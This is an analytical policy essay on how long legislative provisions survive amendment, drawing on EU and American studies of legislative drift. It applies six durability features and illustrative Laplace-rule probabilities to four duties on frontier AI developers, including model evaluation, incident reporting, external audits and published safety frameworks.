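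*EU law revisions and legislative drift* (Borghetto and Mäder, 2014) traced the revisions of 158 major EU acts between 1958 and 2003. It found that major revisions were more likely when decision-makers' preferences had shifted since adoption, a change political scientists call legislative drift.

Drift has been strong since 2024. *The Politics of Simplifying an Elephant* (2026), from the Martens Centre, a think tank linked to the centre-right European People's Party, records that 19 heads of state or government wrote to the president of the European Council in October 2025 to urge simplification. It also notes that opinion is strongly divided and that critics see simplification as deregulation. Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Road to Constitutional Drift* (2025) argues that omnibus laws, once a technical tool for consolidating texts, are now used to make substantive policy changes. If Borghetto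 and Mäder are right, figures from the 2019–2024 term overstate how safe a provision is now.

### The first thirty months

Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, collected more than 2,500 national laws passed in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012. For each month, they estimated the chance that a law not yet amended would be amended. In all four countries, the risk was highest in the first 20 to 30 months, then fell steeply. American studies had put the risky period at about ten years.

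Two EU laws match this timing. Legislators finished cutting the due diligence directive 21 months after its adoption, and the amendment to the AI Act appeared 24 months after the original. These cases only illustrate the pattern, because they attracted attention by being reopened early. Still, many EU laws have a two-year transition, which puts the start date of their duties inside the riskiest period.

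Brenner and Fazekas also compared laws with different features:

- Laws that had gone through an impact assessment had a 32–42% lower rate of first amendment.
- Each additional 1,000 words went with a rate 0.8% higher. If that pattern holds for very long laws, one that is 50,000 words longer than another would face a rate about 49% higher.
- Laws passed by coalition governments had a rate roughly a fifth lower, although the statistical evidence for this is weak.

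The paper describes these as associations. Governments choose which laws to assess and may choose those they already expect to last. An assessment also helps only if it is done at the right time. The Commission began its study of the hormone criteria after the law had been adopted, and the study delayed the duty.

### Reforms that create their own supporters

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examines why some American reforms last while legislators quietly reverse others. It covers taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government procurement, and concludes that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests and institutions and create supporters of the new one.

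Airline deregulation is the clearest case. Kelman (2008) explains in *How to sustain reforms*, a book review, that deregulation abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had been an advocate of the old system. Carriers that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, new airlines appeared, and companies invested in routes that suited the new market. Anyone who wanted to restore the old rules would have had to defeat businesses that depended on deregulation.

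A safety duty creates supporters less easily, because it costs companies money and spreads the benefit across the public. Some businesses do gain, such as the companies that assess products under the AI Act, which complained in 2025 that late preparations were holding up the system. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* warns against relying on laws to create their own supporters. It discusses President Obama's health insurance and banking laws, and argues that political scientists have paid too little attention to how fragile inherited commitments are.

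A law that nobody could change would not last well. *Designing Climate Policy in the European Union* shows that EU climate laws combine devices for durability with devices for flexibility. The AI Act does the same with its computing threshold, which is written into the law but which the Commission can update by delegated act. Without that power the threshold would become obsolete, but the power also gives companies an opportunity to lobby for a higher one. Jordan's *The durability–flexibility dialectic* describes the aim as a policy that withstands short-term turbulence, which leaves room for this kind of adjustment.

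### Six features that help a provision last

The EU and American cases suggest six features to look for:

- A precise duty in an article. The AI Act's maximum fine passed unchanged from the announcement to the January 2024 text, while the limit to serious crime, which nobody had defined, vanished in drafting.
- A fixed date. Sweden could win its case over the hormone criteria because the law set one. The privacy icons had no date, and the Commission never designed them.
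- No need for further rules. Financial firms must still disclose information about ESG ratings although the Commission has postponed the details.
- A supervisor able to act. Companies had to report serious AI incidents from August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not penalise them for staying silent.
- Firms that have already invested in compliance. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which companies were still preparing for, and left the duties for general-purpose models alone.
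- An organised defender. Five groups in the Parliament opposed France over the Digital Services Act, whereas Svenja Hahn had little visible support when she objected to the facial recognition rule.

None of these features guarantees that a provision will survive. The duty to ensure AI literacy was in an article, had applied since February 2025 and needed no further rules, but legislators still weakened it. Well-organised defenders did not fully protect the due diligence directive. Such features are also easier to find once the outcome is known, so they need testing on laws that were not used to find them.

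### Four duties on frontier AI developers

The table applies the six features to four duties. Its last two rows add a rough calculation from past occasions when lawmakers could have weakened each duty: the EU's 2026 amendment, New York's rewriting of the RAISE Act, California's move from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53, and the removal of yearly audits from a draft of SB 53. Each occasion counts only for the duties it concerned. A duty counts as surviving if it still bound the largest developers with the same content.

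The final row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of surviving the next occasion at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* survivals on *n* occasions. The rule avoids assigning a 100% chance after a single survival. With so few occasions, the probabilities are illustrations and not forecasts.

| | Model evaluation | Incident reporting | External evaluation | Published safety frameworks |
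|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis | AI Act, Article 55 | Article 55, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | White House Accord | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| Precise duty in an article | Yes, but the choice of tests is open | Exact deadlines in the states, "without undue delay" in the EU | No | Yes, but each company writes the content |
| Fixed date | In force since August 2025 | In force in the EU and California, January 2027 in New York | Auditor due by 31 December 2026, no date for the audit | In force in California, January 2027 in New York |
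| Works without further rules | Yes, with detail from the code of practice | Yes | No, the companies must still write the standards | Yes |
| Supervisor able to act | AI Office, with few staff | AI Office and state attorneys general | None | State attorneys general |
| Firms have invested | Yes, most large developers signed the code | Yes, under the code and state law | Not yet | Yes |
| Organised defender | Civil society groups and researchers | The same groups | Possibly the auditors, once they have contracts | The state legislators behind the laws |
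| Occasions survived | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Illustrative chance next time | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The figure for incident reporting is probably too low. Its one loss came when California extended the deadline for ordinary incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, which weakened the duty without removing it. Incident reporting also has separate legal bases in Europe and America. If each version had a 0.60 chance of surviving and the two were independent, the probability that at least one survived would be 0.84.

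Published frameworks are less durable than they look. The duty to publish can remain in force after a company has dropped most of its original commitments, and having that duty in two state laws adds little protection against a federal override.

Model evaluation and incident reporting are in Article 55, and one amendment could weaken both. Multiplying their survival probabilities would therefore overstate the risk of losing at least one.

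The external evaluation requirement lacks nearly every feature that helps a provision survive, and lawmakers have removed it on both recorded occasions. Its chances could improve quickly if the six companies hire auditors by the end of December, because the audit firms would then have a commercial reason to defend it.

### Data that would replace the illustrations

Better estimates would require tracking individual provisions, since the same law often keeps one duty and loses another. For a sample of laws, researchers could compare each provision across the compromise text sent to Coreper, the published law and every later version. They would record the six features for each provision before checking whether it was kept, diluted, delayed or dropped. They would also need a separate record of when each secondary rule was due and when it appeared.

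Much of the data is public. Ovadek (2025) used a free software package to access EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and counted 142,770 regulations and 4,364 directives by January 2025. *The evolution of EU law* (Mäder and Borghetto, 2012) linked a selection of major laws to their amendments between 1958 and 2002.

Software could find the changed passages, but people would have to read each one to judge its importance. A measure like Laloux's would count deleting "serious" from the facial recognition rule as one edit and replacing "prior" with "ex ante" as two, although the deletion changes the meaning more. The drafting stage would remain the hardest to measure, because the text that negotiators agreed on is often not public.

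The sample would also have to be large. To estimate a true survival rate of 0.95 at one stage to within two percentage points, researchers would need about 460 provisions, and more if many came from the same law. Even then, errors of that size at all seven stages could put the estimated overall chance of survival between 0.60 and 0.81.
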